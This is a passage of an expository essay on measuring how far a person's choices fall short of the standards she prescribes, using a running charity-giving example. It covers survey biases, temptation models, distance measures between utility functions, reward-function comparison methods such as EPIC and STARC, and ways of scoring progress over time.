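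A person may also have no complete ranking to recover. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, point out that a person can hold several values that can't be measured against one another, and that it takes an argument to show that a rational person must make all her decisions by one criterion. Mara may have no view on whether one ought to break a promise to a friend in order to help a stranger. If the questionnaire forces her to pick an answer, the observer will fit a function to a ranking she doesn't have. It would help to let her answer "I can't say" and to record that separately from "they are equally good".

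Sen and Williams also complain that utilitarians leave out too much information, such as who does what to whom, when they judge actions only by the total utility that results. An observer's list of options can have the same fault. Mara might think that one ought to hand over 20 to a neighbour who lent it, but not to a stranger in equal need. If the list describes only sums of money and needs, she will seem to contradict herself, although she is applying a principle about debts.

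### What distorts the answers

People use "should" and "ought" for several purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the sentence "If you want to get drunk every evening, you should work in a bar." A speaker can truthfully say this about means to an end without recommending the job to anyone. If a survey mentions tax relief and then asks what people should give, respondents may answer with advice about tax.

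Describing only part of an option can also cause confusion. The encyclopedia entry gives the philosopher Bob Hale's example of someone who is willing to say "Light the fuse and step back three paces" but not "Light the fuse", because he knows his listener would get carried away and forget to step back. Likewise, Mara might think one ought to cancel a subscription and give 20, but not that someone who will keep the subscription ought to give 20 and miss the rent. An observer who asks her only about giving 20 won't know whether her answer assumes the subscription is cancelled.

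Even a clear answer may be insincere. Baron (1996), in *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility*, treats moral talk as a way of influencing the standards that other people follow. If this is right, people have reasons to endorse norms whether or not they accept them. The poorest people gain if others accept a rule that favours the worst off, and the rich probably gain from a rule that maximises total wealth. Baron notes that someone who endorses a rule out of self-interest has to disguise that motive as altruism, because nobody else has a selfish reason to go along with the rule.

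Altruism can also lead people to prescribe much more than they do. Suppose that Mara cares about each other person's good A times as much as her own, and that by endorsing a norm she can get one listener to do an extra amount of good, G, for her and for each of N other people. By Baron's formula, endorsing the norm is worth

G + AGN

to her. If A is 0.05, G is 1 and N is 100, this comes to 1 + 5 = 6. But giving up 1 unit of her own good to bring a stranger 1 unit would gain her only 0.05. The same utility function can therefore make someone a reluctant giver and an enthusiastic preacher. Baron offers the formula to explain why altruists bother to endorse norms, and the application to gaps between words and deeds is mine. It suggests asking Mara whether she disapproves of her own gift of 5, since hoping that others will give more doesn't commit her to that.

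Many people want to look good. Anonymous questionnaires should help with this, but not with people who have fooled themselves. Harsanyi describes people who pretend to have a fashionable or sophisticated preference and eventually convince themselves that they have it. Such people may no longer know what they really prefer. I see no reason why the same couldn't happen with prescriptions.

It also costs Mara nothing to say 20. The usual worry about hypothetical questions is that people promise more than they would pay, and a later section reports how much more. It's less obvious what the right stakes would be for prescriptions. If we made Mara hand over whatever she named, we would be measuring her choices again. We could instead tell a group that one member's proposed rule, picked at random, will apply to all of them. This gives everyone a reason to think carefully, but also gives the richer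 members a reason to propose a rule that suits the rich. I don't know of a way to raise the stakes that avoids this.

Finally, there may be no settled attitude behind an answer. Researchers who study *choice blindness* test for this by secretly altering a person's answer and then asking her to explain it. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg applied the method to moral attitudes in a 2012 survey. Suppose Mara prescribed 20, but the altered form says 5. If she defends 5 as fluently as she would have defended 20, we should put less trust in her original answer. But she might also have trusted the form more than her memory, or gone along with it to be polite, so the observer would want to ask her again later without altering her answer.

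Prescriptions may also change with circumstances. De Vita gives the example of a boy in north-eastern Brazil who has to work instead of going to school. He and his parents may rank more income above schooling, partly because schooling isn't a realistic option for them. Similarly, someone who has never had 20 to spare might say that nobody ought to give that much, then change her mind after a pay rise. We would then have to decide whether her standard had changed or had always depended on income.

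An observer can find out how firmly someone holds a standard by showing her that she has broken it. In a 2022 study, the economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which axioms of rational choice they endorsed and whether they would revise choices that broke them. Suppose the person in the earlier example, who pays 10 for a gamble when reversing the amounts would have given her the same chances for 8, has endorsed the principle that one shouldn't pay more for the same chances. If she changes her choice, she treats it as a mistake by her own standard. If she gives up the principle, she never held it very firmly or hadn't understood it. If she keeps both, the observer has found a real gap between what she endorses and what she does.

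The same procedure would work for Mara. An observer would show her the 20 she prescribed next to the 5 she gave, and ask whether she wants to change either. The drawback is that people like to appear consistent. If she lowers her prescription to 8 on the spot, she may have realised that 20 was too much to ask, or she may just be embarrassed.

### When people choose to be bound

Some actions also reveal which motives people would like to have. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a *second-order desire*. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and wish that he didn't. An evaluation function extends the idea from a single wish to a whole ranking.

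Harsanyi discusses a drug addict who enjoys the drug and dreads withdrawal, but has concluded after careful thought that he would be better off quitting. He seldom resists the urge when it comes, so an observer who sees only his daily choices will infer that he prefers the drug. Harsanyi thinks that if the addict is serious about quitting, as he might show by seeking medical help, we must accept quitting as his real preference. He adds that if another addict concludes, after equally careful thought, that he is better off continuing, we must accept that too.

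Whether or not we call either preference the real one, seeking help is itself a choice. An observer can learn from it by including choices that restrict later choices. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer built a model for this purpose. A *menu* is the set of options from which a person will choose later. The function u ranks the options as she would if she could commit herself in advance, and v measures how tempting each one is. The value of a menu A is

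U(A) = max(u + v) − max(v),

where she takes each maximum over the options in A. She will pick the option with the highest u + v, and the formula subtracts the pull of the most tempting option available, whether or not she picks it.

Suppose someone must either give away a sum of money or keep it, with u(give) = 3, u(keep) = 1, v(give) = 0 and v(keep) = 3.

| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value of the menu |
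|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Keep only | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Give or keep | 4 | 3 | 1 |

If she is free to choose, she keeps the money, because 4 is more than 3. But she values the menu with only giving at 3 and the menu with both options at 1, so she would sacrifice up to 2 units of utility to remove the option of keeping the money.

If the temptation is weaker, with v(keep) = 1.5, she gives even when she is free to keep the money, because her total is 3 for giving and 2.5 for keeping. Yet the menu with both options is worth only 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 to her, so she would still pay to remove the temptation. She does what she thinks is right but finds it a strain. An observer who saw only her gifts would miss that strain, just as we would miss Mara's resentment if we saw only her standing order.

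The model lets an observer recover two functions from a person's choices alone. What she picks on the day depends on u + v, and what she commits herself to in advance depends on u. Her prescribed utility function can differ from u. A man who locks his biscuits away may not think anyone else ought to, in which case his u is a plan for himself rather than a prescription. To learn what he prescribes, the observer still has to ask him what other people in his position should do.

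Conversely, someone may prescribe giving, know that she will be tempted, and still refuse to be bound because she might need the money. Suppose there is a one in five chance of an emergency in which giving would be disastrous, with u(give) = −10. Being bound to give is then worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−10) = 0.4, while staying free is still worth 1. So she turns down the commitment, though she is as tempted as before.

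Critics also object that some apparent demand for commitment is noise. People who choose carelessly will sometimes sign a binding contract even if they have nothing to gain from it. Suppose that 20 people out of 100 have the strong temptation in the table, the other 80 have none, and all of them follow the logit rule with b = 1. Signing a contract to give lowers a person's utility by 1 unit. For a tempted person, signing is worth 3 − 1 = 2 and staying free is worth 1, so she signs 73% of the time. For the others, signing is worth 2 and staying free is worth 3, so they sign 27% of the time. About 36 people will sign, including about 22 who have no temptation and lose 1 unit of utility by signing.

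Making the offer twice would help. If people's errors on the two occasions are unrelated, about two-thirds of those who sign both times will be tempted, compared with two-fifths of those who sign once. The observer could also ask people why they signed. But a signature on its own is weak evidence of a second-order desire, especially if the person gives up little by signing.

### Can you want to change your own utility function?

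Some people think this way of talking is confused. If Mara wants to change her utility function, they say, then it doesn't describe what she wants, so it isn't really her utility function. We could add a second function for what she wants to want, but then we would have to ask whether she wants to change that one too, and so on without end.

Suppose someone offers Mara a pill that would raise her weight on giving from 0.05 to 0.20, so that she would give 20 a month. Her current function assigns a value of 4.41 to keeping 95 and giving 5, and 4.31 to keeping 80 and giving 20. That loss is as bad as having 91 to divide instead of 100. The function therefore predicts that she would refuse the pill, and would even pay up to 9 a month to avoid it. If she takes it gladly, that prediction is wrong.

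But we fitted that function only to how she divides 100 a month, not to everything she cares about. Whether to take the pill is a different kind of choice. If a larger function covered both kinds of choice and everything else she cares about, she would have no reason to want it changed. Gul and Pesendorfer's U is a modest example, since a person can follow it consistently when choosing between menus while wishing that she weren't tempted. The objection therefore holds for a function that covers everything she cares about, but the observer's functions never cover that much.

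The regress isn't very worrying either. We need a third function only if Mara has opinions about which evaluation functions are better to have. She may have a few, but at some point she will have nothing more to say, and the observer can stop there.

People can also want to change a motive because the change would serve motives they already have. Someone who wants to be fit might try to learn to enjoy running, because people who enjoy running do more of it. She isn't judging her motives by any higher standard. If she could get fit without running, she might lose interest in learning to like it.

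The observer could therefore ask Mara whether she would still want to care more about giving if a standing order sent 20 a month to the charity regardless of how she felt. If she says no, she only wanted the charity to get the money, and her prescription already covers that. If she says yes, she cares about what kind of person she is, and the observer will also need her evaluation function.

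## How is the distance between two utility functions measured?

Suppose the observer has fitted one utility function to Mara's choices and another to her prescriptions. The distance between them shouldn't depend on the arbitrary zero or unit of either function. It should be zero when the same choices maximize both, and it should grow with the loss the disagreement causes. Several measures roughly meet these requirements, but they can give very different distances for the same two functions.

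The straight-line distance between two utility functions, treated as lists of numbers, can be a misleading measure of how much they disagree. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that this distance can be large when the functions agree and small when they disagree. Multiplying a function by 100 puts it far from the original without changing how it ranks anything. Shrinking a function and its exact opposite toward zero brings them as close together as we like, although they still rank everything in opposite orders.

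Researchers therefore look for a *pseudometric*, a measure of distance that can be zero for two functions that aren't identical. It otherwise works like distance on a map, in that it is the same in both directions and going through a third point is never shorter.

### One disagreement, three distances

Suppose Mara has four options, and both of her functions are cardinal.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
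| Revealed utility | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed utility | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The *Kendall distance* is the share of pairs of options that the two functions rank in opposite orders. Here the functions disagree on two of the six pairs, A/B and A/C, so the distance is 2/6, or 0.33. This measure uses only the order of the options, so it also works for ordinal functions, but it gives a trivial reversal the same weight as a serious one.

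The *Pearson distance* takes the sizes of the gaps into account. Both functions have an average of 2. Subtracting it leaves (2, 1, −1, −2) and (−1, 2, 1, −2). Multiplying these lists entry by entry and adding up gives −2 + 2 − 1 + 4 = 3, and the squares in each list add up to 10, so the correlation r is 3/10. The distance is

√((1 − r)/2) = √0.35 = 0.59.

The distance is 0 if one function is a rescaled copy of the other and 1 if it is a rescaled copy of the other's opposite. Two unrelated functions score about 0.71, so a distance of 0.59 is closer to the score for unrelated functions than to 0.

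*Regret* is the share of possible utility Mara loses by acting on the wrong function. If she takes A, her revealed favourite, she gets 1 prescribed unit, whereas B, the prescribed favourite, would have given her 4 and the worst option 0. She loses 3 of a possible 4 units, so her regret is 0.75. Unlike the other two distances, regret depends on which function she acts on and which is used to measure the loss. If she takes B and the loss is measured in revealed units, she loses only 1 of 4, so her regret is 0.25.

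All three numbers depend on which options are on the list. The next table shows what happens if A becomes unavailable, or if we instead add an option E so bad that both functions give it −20.

| Options | Kendall distance | Pearson distance | Regret from taking the revealed favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| B, C, D | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

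Without A, the two functions rank everything the same way, and Mara can follow either one without loss. When E is added, she still takes A and loses 3 units of prescribed utility, but every distance falls because the functions agree about how bad E is. An observer could therefore make almost anyone look principled by adding terrible options to the questionnaire that both functions rate about equally low.

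Removing an option can also expose a disagreement. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, imagine a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a machine that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as the machine can reach A, it does what the user wants, and its measured regret is zero. When it can't reach A, it goes to C, the user's least favourite.

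### When part of the ranking is unknown

These calculations need complete utility functions, but prescriptions are often incomplete. Suppose Mara can give 5, 20 or 50, and her choices show that she prefers 5 to 20 and 20 to 50. She says one ought to give 20 but hasn't said whether 5 or 50 would be worse.

Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto (2001), in *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II*, propose a *probabilistic distance* for such cases. For two complete rankings, it is the probability that they disagree about two options picked at random. It differs from the Kendall distance only in that the two picks can be the same option, which lowers the distance for our four options from 0.33 to 0.25. For incomplete rankings, they average the distance over all the ways of completing them.

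We can do this for Mara, leaving out ties and counting only pairs of different options. Her prescriptions reverse one of the three pairs if 50 is worse than 5 by her standards, and two if 5 is worse. The average fraction of pairs reversed is 0.5.

When the options are lotteries, there are usually infinitely many ways to fill in the preferences a person hasn't stated. Ha and colleagues use answers from 44 students at the University of Michigan to 42 questions about how long they would like to live. A typical question asks how many years of life for certain would be as good as a 50% chance of m years and a 50% chance of n. If the answer is p, then u(m) + u(n) = 2u(p). Each answer rules out some utility functions. To compare two students, the algorithm samples at random from the functions that remain for each, draws random lotteries, and counts how often the two students' sampled functions rank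 them differently. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this works even if the students answered different questions.

The method gives two identical but incomplete rankings a positive distance, because the missing parts might differ. Ha and colleagues consider this desirable when the rankings belong to different people. They wanted a system to fill in a new user's preferences from those of earlier users with similar tastes, and an earlier version of the method made a film recommender more accurate than correlation did. But if Mara's choices and prescriptions agree on every pair we know about, we shouldn't tell her that she falls short. For her, it is better to report the range, from 0.33 to 0.67, than the average of 0.5. Asking her whether 5 or 50 is worse would determine the distance.

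### How much of the budget a choice wastes

It is hard to judge whether a loss of 3 units of prescribed utility is large, so economists convert the loss into money. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, starts from a given utility function and finds the smallest budget that could have achieved the same utility as the person's actual choice. Dividing that budget by what she spent gives an efficiency score. Afriat's index is similar, but it measures how well the choices fit any well-behaved utility function rather than the particular one the observer supplies.

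For Mara, we supply the prescribed function, with a = 0.20. Keeping 95 and giving 5 has a prescribed utility of

0.8 ln 95 + 0.2 ln 5 = 3.965.

If she had a budget of M and divided it as she prescribes, she would keep 0.8M and give 0.2M. The prescribed utility would be

0.8 ln(0.8M) + 0.2 ln(0.2M) = ln M − 0.500.

The two are equal when ln M = 4.465, so M is about 87. By her prescribed function, what she does with 100 is only as good as keeping about 70 and giving about 17, which takes only 87. Her efficiency score is therefore 0.87, meaning she wastes 13% of her budget.

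The calculation uses only the ranking, so rescaling the function or transforming it in any other way that preserves the order doesn't change the score. Like regret, the score depends on which function we judge by. If we judge the prescribed split by Mara's revealed function instead, it scores 0.91, which is why that function implied she would pay up to 9 a month to avoid the pill.

A score of this kind can be high even when a choice is far from the best one. Varian argues that this is an advantage. If someone hardly cares which of two goods she gets, a model can predict her purchases badly even though she does nearly as well as she could. How much an error wastes also depends on its direction. Giving 35 and giving 5 both miss Mara's standard by 15, but giving 35 wastes only 5%.

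Varian thinks the acceptable amount of waste depends on the problem, but says that 5% is probably a reasonable threshold. By that standard, Mara would be close enough to her prescription if she gave 10, because that would waste only 4%. She might well object that 10 is half of what she said anyone ought to give. Varian wanted to know whether people roughly maximise a function, and a threshold that suits that question may be far too lenient for judging whether someone lives up to their principles.

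### What the formula contributes

Mara's 0.87 also depends on the logarithms in her formula. The following functions all prescribe giving a fifth of any budget, where x is what she keeps and y is what the charity receives.

| Prescribed function | Best gift out of 100 | Efficiency score for giving 5 | Best gift if a sponsor doubles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2√x + √y | 20 | 0.94 | 33 |
| 0.8 ln x + 0.2 ln y | 20 | 0.87 | 20 |
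| −16/x − 1/y | 20 | 0.68 | 15 |

The two functions differ in how easily extra money for Mara can make up for less money for the charity. Under the square roots, it does so fairly easily, and her small gift wastes little of her budget. Under the fractions, extra money for her is a poor substitute, and the gift wastes nearly a third. The observer couldn't learn which function is right from her answers about ordinary gifts, but could from her answer about a doubled gift.

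The same thing happens with real data. Varian fitted a function of Mara's type to total US consumption. Adrangi and Raffiee (1999), in *Functional form bias in goodness-of-fit optimizing models*, fitted a more flexible family of functions to his data, one that includes all three functions in the table, and found a sizeable bias in the efficiency index.

Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2018), in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, show how to calculate the share of the waste that comes from the formula. They take the average waste under the best function in the chosen family, such as Mara's formula with the best value of a, and subtract the lowest average waste possible under any well-behaved function. The difference is the misfit of the formula. The amount subtracted measures inconsistency, because no well-behaved function could remove it.

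For example, the shopper who buys coffee and tea chooses (4, 3) at prices (1, 2) and (3, 4) at prices (2, 1). These choices are consistent, so some utility function fits them with no waste. The best-fitting function of Mara's type weights the two goods equally, and under it she could have reached the same utility each time by spending 9.8 instead of 10. The 2% waste is therefore due entirely to the formula for that type of function.

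If she instead buys (2, 4) and (4, 2) at those prices, her choices conflict. The best function of Mara's type again has equal weights, but according to it, she could have got the same utility from each purchase by spending only 8. A function outside the family could fit one purchase perfectly and show about 20% waste on the other, so the average waste would be about 10%.

| Purchases | Average waste under the best formula | Due to inconsistency | Due to the formula |
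|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) and (3, 4) | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| (2, 4) and (4, 2) | 20% | 10% | 10% |

An observer can extend this idea to prescriptions. Suppose Mara faces many budgets, and her choices waste an average of 15% of each budget when judged by her prescribed function, but 4% when judged by the best-fitting revealed function of the same type. Then 4 of the 15 points reflect inconsistent choices or a formula that fits her preferences poorly, because they would remain even if she had prescribed the revealed function itself. The other 11 points are due to the difference between the two functions.

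Halevy and colleagues also tested whether minimising waste recovers preferences better than the usual method, which minimises the distance between predicted and actual quantities. First, 203 people chose from budget lines, as in the two-account experiments. A computer immediately fitted a function to each person's choices by both methods. It then offered each person pairs of options that the two functions ranked differently, so each choice matched the prediction of only one method. The waste method predicted about 54% of the choices. Among people for whom one method predicted more than two-thirds of choices, the better method was the waste method for almost 60%. The waste method did better still, predicting 62.5% of choices, among people whose fitted functions implied that they sometimes sought risk. These margins are modest, but the experiment is unusual in checking a measure of distance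 against people's later choices.

Chen and colleagues describe a measure that doesn't use money, the *swaps index*, which is the share of the budget set that is strictly better than what the person chose. By Mara's prescribed function, every gift between 5 and about 45 is better than giving 5, so 40% of her possible splits were better than the one she chose. This may be easier to explain to her than a waste of 13%.

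Lanier and colleagues measure overpayment over a whole record, and the same calculation can be done for one given utility function. Suppose someone divides each month's money exactly as she prescribes, but has 50 one month and 150 the next. With a logarithmic function, 87 in each month would have been as good, so she wastes about 13% of the total even though each month's score is perfect. Whether this should count against her depends on whether her prescription covers when to spend, and Mara's doesn't.

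### Comparing reward functions

When behaviour involves a sequence of steps, a measure of distance between reward functions has to remove potential shaping, then remove differences in scale, and then compare what remains.

Gleave and colleagues proposed the first such measure, the *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison*, or EPIC. For a step from state s to state s′ by action a, it replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

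R(s, a, s′) + the average of [βR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − βR(S, A, S′)],

where A is a random action and S and S′ are random states. Suppose shaping has lowered the reward for every step out of s by 5. Then the average reward for leaving s is also 5 lower, and subtracting it cancels the change. The term for leaving s′ does the same for steps into s′, and the last term removes any constant. EPIC then takes the Pearson distance between the two adjusted functions over a chosen spread of steps, called the *coverage distribution*.

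Skalse and colleagues later proposed a family of measures called STARC, for "standardised reward comparison". One way to compute them is easy to follow in Omar's case. Choose any fixed policy, such as tossing a coin at every fork, and let V(s) be the total reward Omar can expect from state s onward if he follows it. Then replace the reward for each step with

the average of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + βV(S′)],

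where the average is over the places S′ where the step might lead.

Omar's original rewards were 0.25 for reaching his friend's house and −1.75 for the rest of the walk. Shaping changed these to 5.25 and −6.75. With a coin toss at work, his expected total from there is −2 under either version. From the house, it is −1.75 under the original and −6.75 under the shaped version. Again ignoring discounting, the reward for the step to the house becomes 0.25 + 2 − 1.75 = 0.5 under the original and 5.25 + 2 − 6.75 = 0.5 under the shaped version.

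| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work to home directly | −2.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Work to friend's house | 0.25 | 5.25 | 0.5 |
| Friend's house to home | −1.75 | −6.75 | 0 |

The standard form shows how much better each step is than letting the coin decide, and it no longer contains the differences of 5. To remove scale, STARC divides each standard form by a measure of its size, then takes a distance between the results.

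Because STARC averages over where a step might lead, it also treats a one-in-five chance of a chat worth 10 the same as a reward of 2 for passing the house. If that chance changes, the observer has to recompute STARC. EPIC is meant to give one number that holds across environments, so it doesn't depend on how likely each result is.

### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from following the best policy for reward function B, when A is the true one, is at most

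16K × (size of A) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − β).

K reflects how well the coverage distribution represents the steps that the best policies take. The bound approaches zero as the distance does, even in environments the observer has never seen, but it can be very loose. With ten states, two actions, β = 0.95 and every step equally represented, K could be as high as 200, so the distance would be multiplied by 64,000 times the size of A. Even at a distance of 0.01, the bound would then exceed the largest regret possible in such an environment.

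A large EPIC distance does not guarantee regret either. Gleave and colleagues explain that no measure could do so in every environment, because in some environments nothing a person does makes any difference. Skalse and colleagues add that the EPIC distance between two reward functions can be positive even when they rank all policies identically in every environment.

STARC fixes the environment, which lets it bound regret from both above and below. Regret here is the loss, under the true reward function, from switching to a policy that the wrong function rates at least as high. The largest such regret, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is between L and U times the distance, where L and U are positive numbers that don't depend on the reward functions. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same order.

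This is a stricter standard than the regret we calculated for Mara's favourite. Under her revealed function, B is as good as a lottery with a 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of D, because both are worth 3. Under her prescribed function, B is worth 4 and the lottery is worth 0.75. If she switched from B to the lottery, she would lose 3.25 of a possible 4 units, so her worst regret is 0.81, compared with 0.75 for her favourite.

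Skalse and colleagues also prove that any two measures with both guarantees agree up to constant factors, and they conclude that we shouldn't expect to improve much on STARC. But the constants can matter a lot. For a single choice, one way to remove the arbitrary zero is to set the utility of some option to 0. In the four-option example, if we set D's utility to 0, scale both lists to length 1 and halve the straight-line distance between them, we get 0.37. If we set A's utility to 0 instead, we get 0.79. Subtracting the averages, as the Pearson distance does, gives 0.59. All three conventions are legitimate, so distances are comparable only when they are computed in the same way.

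### How the measures perform

In simulations with 49,152 pairs of reward functions, Skalse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between EPIC distance and regret, and 0.86 for the matching version of STARC. A different choice of scaling for EPIC cut its correlation to 0.05.

Their other experiment showed that a distance estimated from samples can be much too high. It compared a reward function with a shaped copy of itself in a simulated task with a robot arm. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was 0.90, on a scale where exact opposites are 2 apart. Noise can only add to the estimate, because the calculation sums absolute differences. The method still ranked the reward functions in the right order, so it could show which of two people is further from what they prescribe, but not that either of them has a gap at all.

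The distance also depends on the coverage distribution. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function called Mirage that matches the true one except near a distant spot in a maze, where it gives a larger reward than the real goal does. The EPIC distance between the two was 0.00005 when measured over the steps of an expert, who never goes near that spot, and 0.40 when measured over a mixture of expert and random steps. A machine trained on Mirage did about as badly as one trained on the worst reward function in the experiment. Similarly, an observer who asks Mara only about ordinary months won't find out that her choices and prescriptions differ in an emergency.

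EPIC compares reward functions on all steps, but a learned reward function may be unreliable for steps it was never trained on. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises this objection and proposes a version that accounts for where actions really lead. Skalse and colleagues show that impossible steps can still affect this version's result, and in their simulations it correlated with regret only very slightly better than EPIC did. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) extends this work to data that contain few of the possible steps, as records of real people usually do.

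### Which measure to use

For someone like Mara, who divides budgets, the efficiency score is usually the best choice because it needs only a ranking and is measured in money. The observer should report it under more than one formula. If her options are a few distinct acts, such as keeping or breaking a promise, there is no budget to waste, so the efficiency score doesn't apply. The Kendall distance is then safer than any measure that relies on the sizes of utilities. If she hasn't ranked every option, the range of the probabilistic distance can be used instead.

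Regret is the right measure for someone about to act on one of the functions, such as a trustee who knows what Mara has chosen in the past but has promised to follow her principles. The trustee should calculate it for the options that will be available. If the decisions come in sequence, STARC suits a known environment, and EPIC is a reasonable substitute when the environment isn't known yet.

The Pearson distance takes little computation and is useful for comparing many people who answered the same questions about the same options. The observer has to choose how much weight to give each option, and by default all options count equally.

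## How is a prescribed change matched with an actual change?

To tell whether Mara is moving toward what she prescribes, the observer has to compare how her choices changed between two dates with how she said they ought to change. A distance measured on one date can't show this. With a single sum of money, the observer compares an actual change of 3 with a prescribed change of 15. But most prescriptions cover several things at once, and a person may make all of the change she prescribed in one of them and none in another.

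### Direction, progress and remainder

Suppose a father says that anyone in his position ought to spend three more hours a week with their children, two fewer at work and one more volunteering. A year later he spends one more hour with his children and one more volunteering, and works as much as before. We can write each change as a vector, a list of numbers in a fixed order. The prescribed change is (3, −2, 1) and the actual change is (1, 0, 1).

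Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the prescribed change has length √14, or 3.74, and the actual change has length √2, or 1.41. The *cosine* measures whether he moved in the right direction:

4 / (3.74 × 1.41) = 0.76.

The cosine is 1 if he changed in exactly the prescribed proportions, 0 if his change was unrelated to the prescription, and −1 if he did the reverse. It ignores how far he moved, so he would score 1 by spending just three more minutes with his children, two fewer at work and one more volunteering. A cosine of 0.76 could also arise by chance. If every direction were equally likely, a random change in three quantities would score at least that high about 12% of the time.

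*Progress* measures how far he went along the prescribed line. We divide the same 4 by the squared length of the prescribed change:

4 / 14 = 0.29.

A score of 1 means he went the full distance, a higher score means he overshot, and a negative score means he went backwards.

The *remainder* is what is left of his change after we take away 0.29 of the prescribed one:

(1, 0, 1) − (0.86, −0.57, 0.29) = (0.14, 0.57, 0.71).

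Its length is 0.93 hours. He did nothing he advised against, but he didn't change things in the proportions he prescribed. He made the full prescribed change to his volunteering but didn't change his working hours.

An observer who reports progress without the remainder can leave out a good deal of what changed. A father who spent two more hours with his children but also worked an hour longer would also score 0.29, since 6 − 2 is again 4. His remainder would be 1.96 hours, about twice the first father's. The list of activities also affects the results. If the first father also took up golf for an hour a week, and the observer added golf to the list with a prescribed change of 0, his progress would stay the same but his cosine would fall to 0.62.

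All these entries are in hours. If one were in money, the scores would depend on how much money the observer treated as equal to an hour. If the entries are weights in a fitted utility function, the observer must fix their scale the same way on both dates. Otherwise someone who only began to choose more carefully, as Omar may have done, would seem to care more about everything.

### Mara's year

Mara prescribed a rise of 15 and made a rise of 3, so her progress is 0.20. Her efficiency score, judged by her prescribed function, rises from 0.87 to 0.93. She was wasting 13% of her budget and now wastes 7%, so her loss has fallen by almost half.

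The two measures differ because the first few units of giving matter most by Mara's own standard. Near the best split, waste grows roughly with the square of the distance from it, so someone who covers a fifth of that distance removes about 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of the waste. The logarithm increases this effect because it makes very small gifts especially bad. Moving from 5 to 8 units saves Mara about 6% of her budget, while moving from 17 to 20 would save only 0.3%.

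The share of the waste she removed depends little on the formula. The square-root and fraction functions also prescribe giving a fifth. Under the square-root function, giving 5 wasted 6% of her budget, and moving to 8 removed 44% of that waste. Under the fraction function, giving 5 wasted 32%, and the same move removed 49% of it.

Mara has made a fifth of the change if she meant that people ought to give 20, but nearly half of the improvement if she cares about how good the resulting split is. The observer should report progress either way, because measuring it doesn't require assuming how bad each shortfall is.

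Her progress depends on whether the observer measures her gifts or her motives. If she gave more only because she forgot less often, her progress in giving is 0.20, but her progress in weights is 0 because her weight on giving stayed at 0.12.

### What would have happened anyway

Suppose similar people who prescribed no change also gave 2 points more that year, on average, because a flood was in the news. Then we can credit Mara with only 1 of her 3 points, and her progress falls to 1/15, or 0.07. This assumes she would have responded to the flood as they did, but people who think they ought to give more might respond more strongly to an appeal.

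When changes are written as vectors, the observer first subtracts the comparison group's average change. If other fathers also gained an hour with their children because the school day got shorter, the first father's own change is (0, 0, 1). His cosine falls from 0.76 to 0.27 and his progress from 0.29 to 0.07.

Even the point we credit to Mara may not be due to her prescription. She might have made new friends who give generously and who influenced both what she says and what she does.

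Her rise could also be *regression to the mean*. Someone who gives unusually little in one year has often had an unusual year, and will tend to give a more typical amount in the next. Suppose people in Mara's position give 10 on average, gifts are equally spread out in both years, and the correlation between one year's gift and the next is 0.8. The expected next gift from someone who gave 5 is

10 + 0.8 × (5 − 10) = 6.

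So we should expect her gift to rise by 1 even if nothing about her has changed. If the comparison group also started at 5, its rise of 2 already includes this regression. But if the group started at 10, its rise is a trend that adds to the regression, so Mara's expected gift is 5 + 1 + 2 = 8. She gave 8, so she gets no credit.

This is a serious problem because the people who most want to change are often those with the lowest scores. Lücke, Quintus and colleagues report in *You can't always get what you want* that a person's current level of a personality trait is the main predictor of whether they want more of it. Someone who answers the questionnaire during a bad week may score low and say they strongly want to improve, then improve when the week is over.

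Across many people, prescribed and actual changes can correlate even if nobody's underlying generosity changes. Both are measured from the first gift, so an unusually low first gift makes both larger. If each person's generosity stays constant, and prescriptions, generosity and each year's random fluctuations are independent with equal variance, the correlation is 0.41. An observer can avoid this by splitting the first year's records, using half of the months to calculate the prescribed change and the other half as the starting point for the actual one.

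### When the prescription moves too

Mara can also close her gap by lowering her standard. Suppose after a year she gives 8 and says one ought to give 10. Her gap has fallen from 15 to 2, but 10 of those 13 points came from her new prescription and only 3 from giving more. Someone who raised both her gift and her standard could have a wider gap than before, despite doing better by her original standard. The observer should therefore measure progress against the original prescription and report the revision separately.

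The revised prescription is sometimes better than the original. Mara may have learned that the charity wastes money, or realised that 20 was too much to ask of anyone with her rent. The observer can check whether she now thinks it acceptable for other people in her position to give 10. If she still disapproves when they do, she has made an exception for herself and hasn't revised her prescription. This check would miss a person who relaxes her standard for everyone in order to feel better about herself. To identify such cases, we need an account of which changes of mind result from applying a person's own standards and which have other causes.

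### Ku's account of what a person would come to value

The philosopher June Ku proposed such an account in the project MetaEthical.AI. She wanted to define an ethical goal for an AI system precisely enough to write it as a computer program. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* introduces the program, which assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it.

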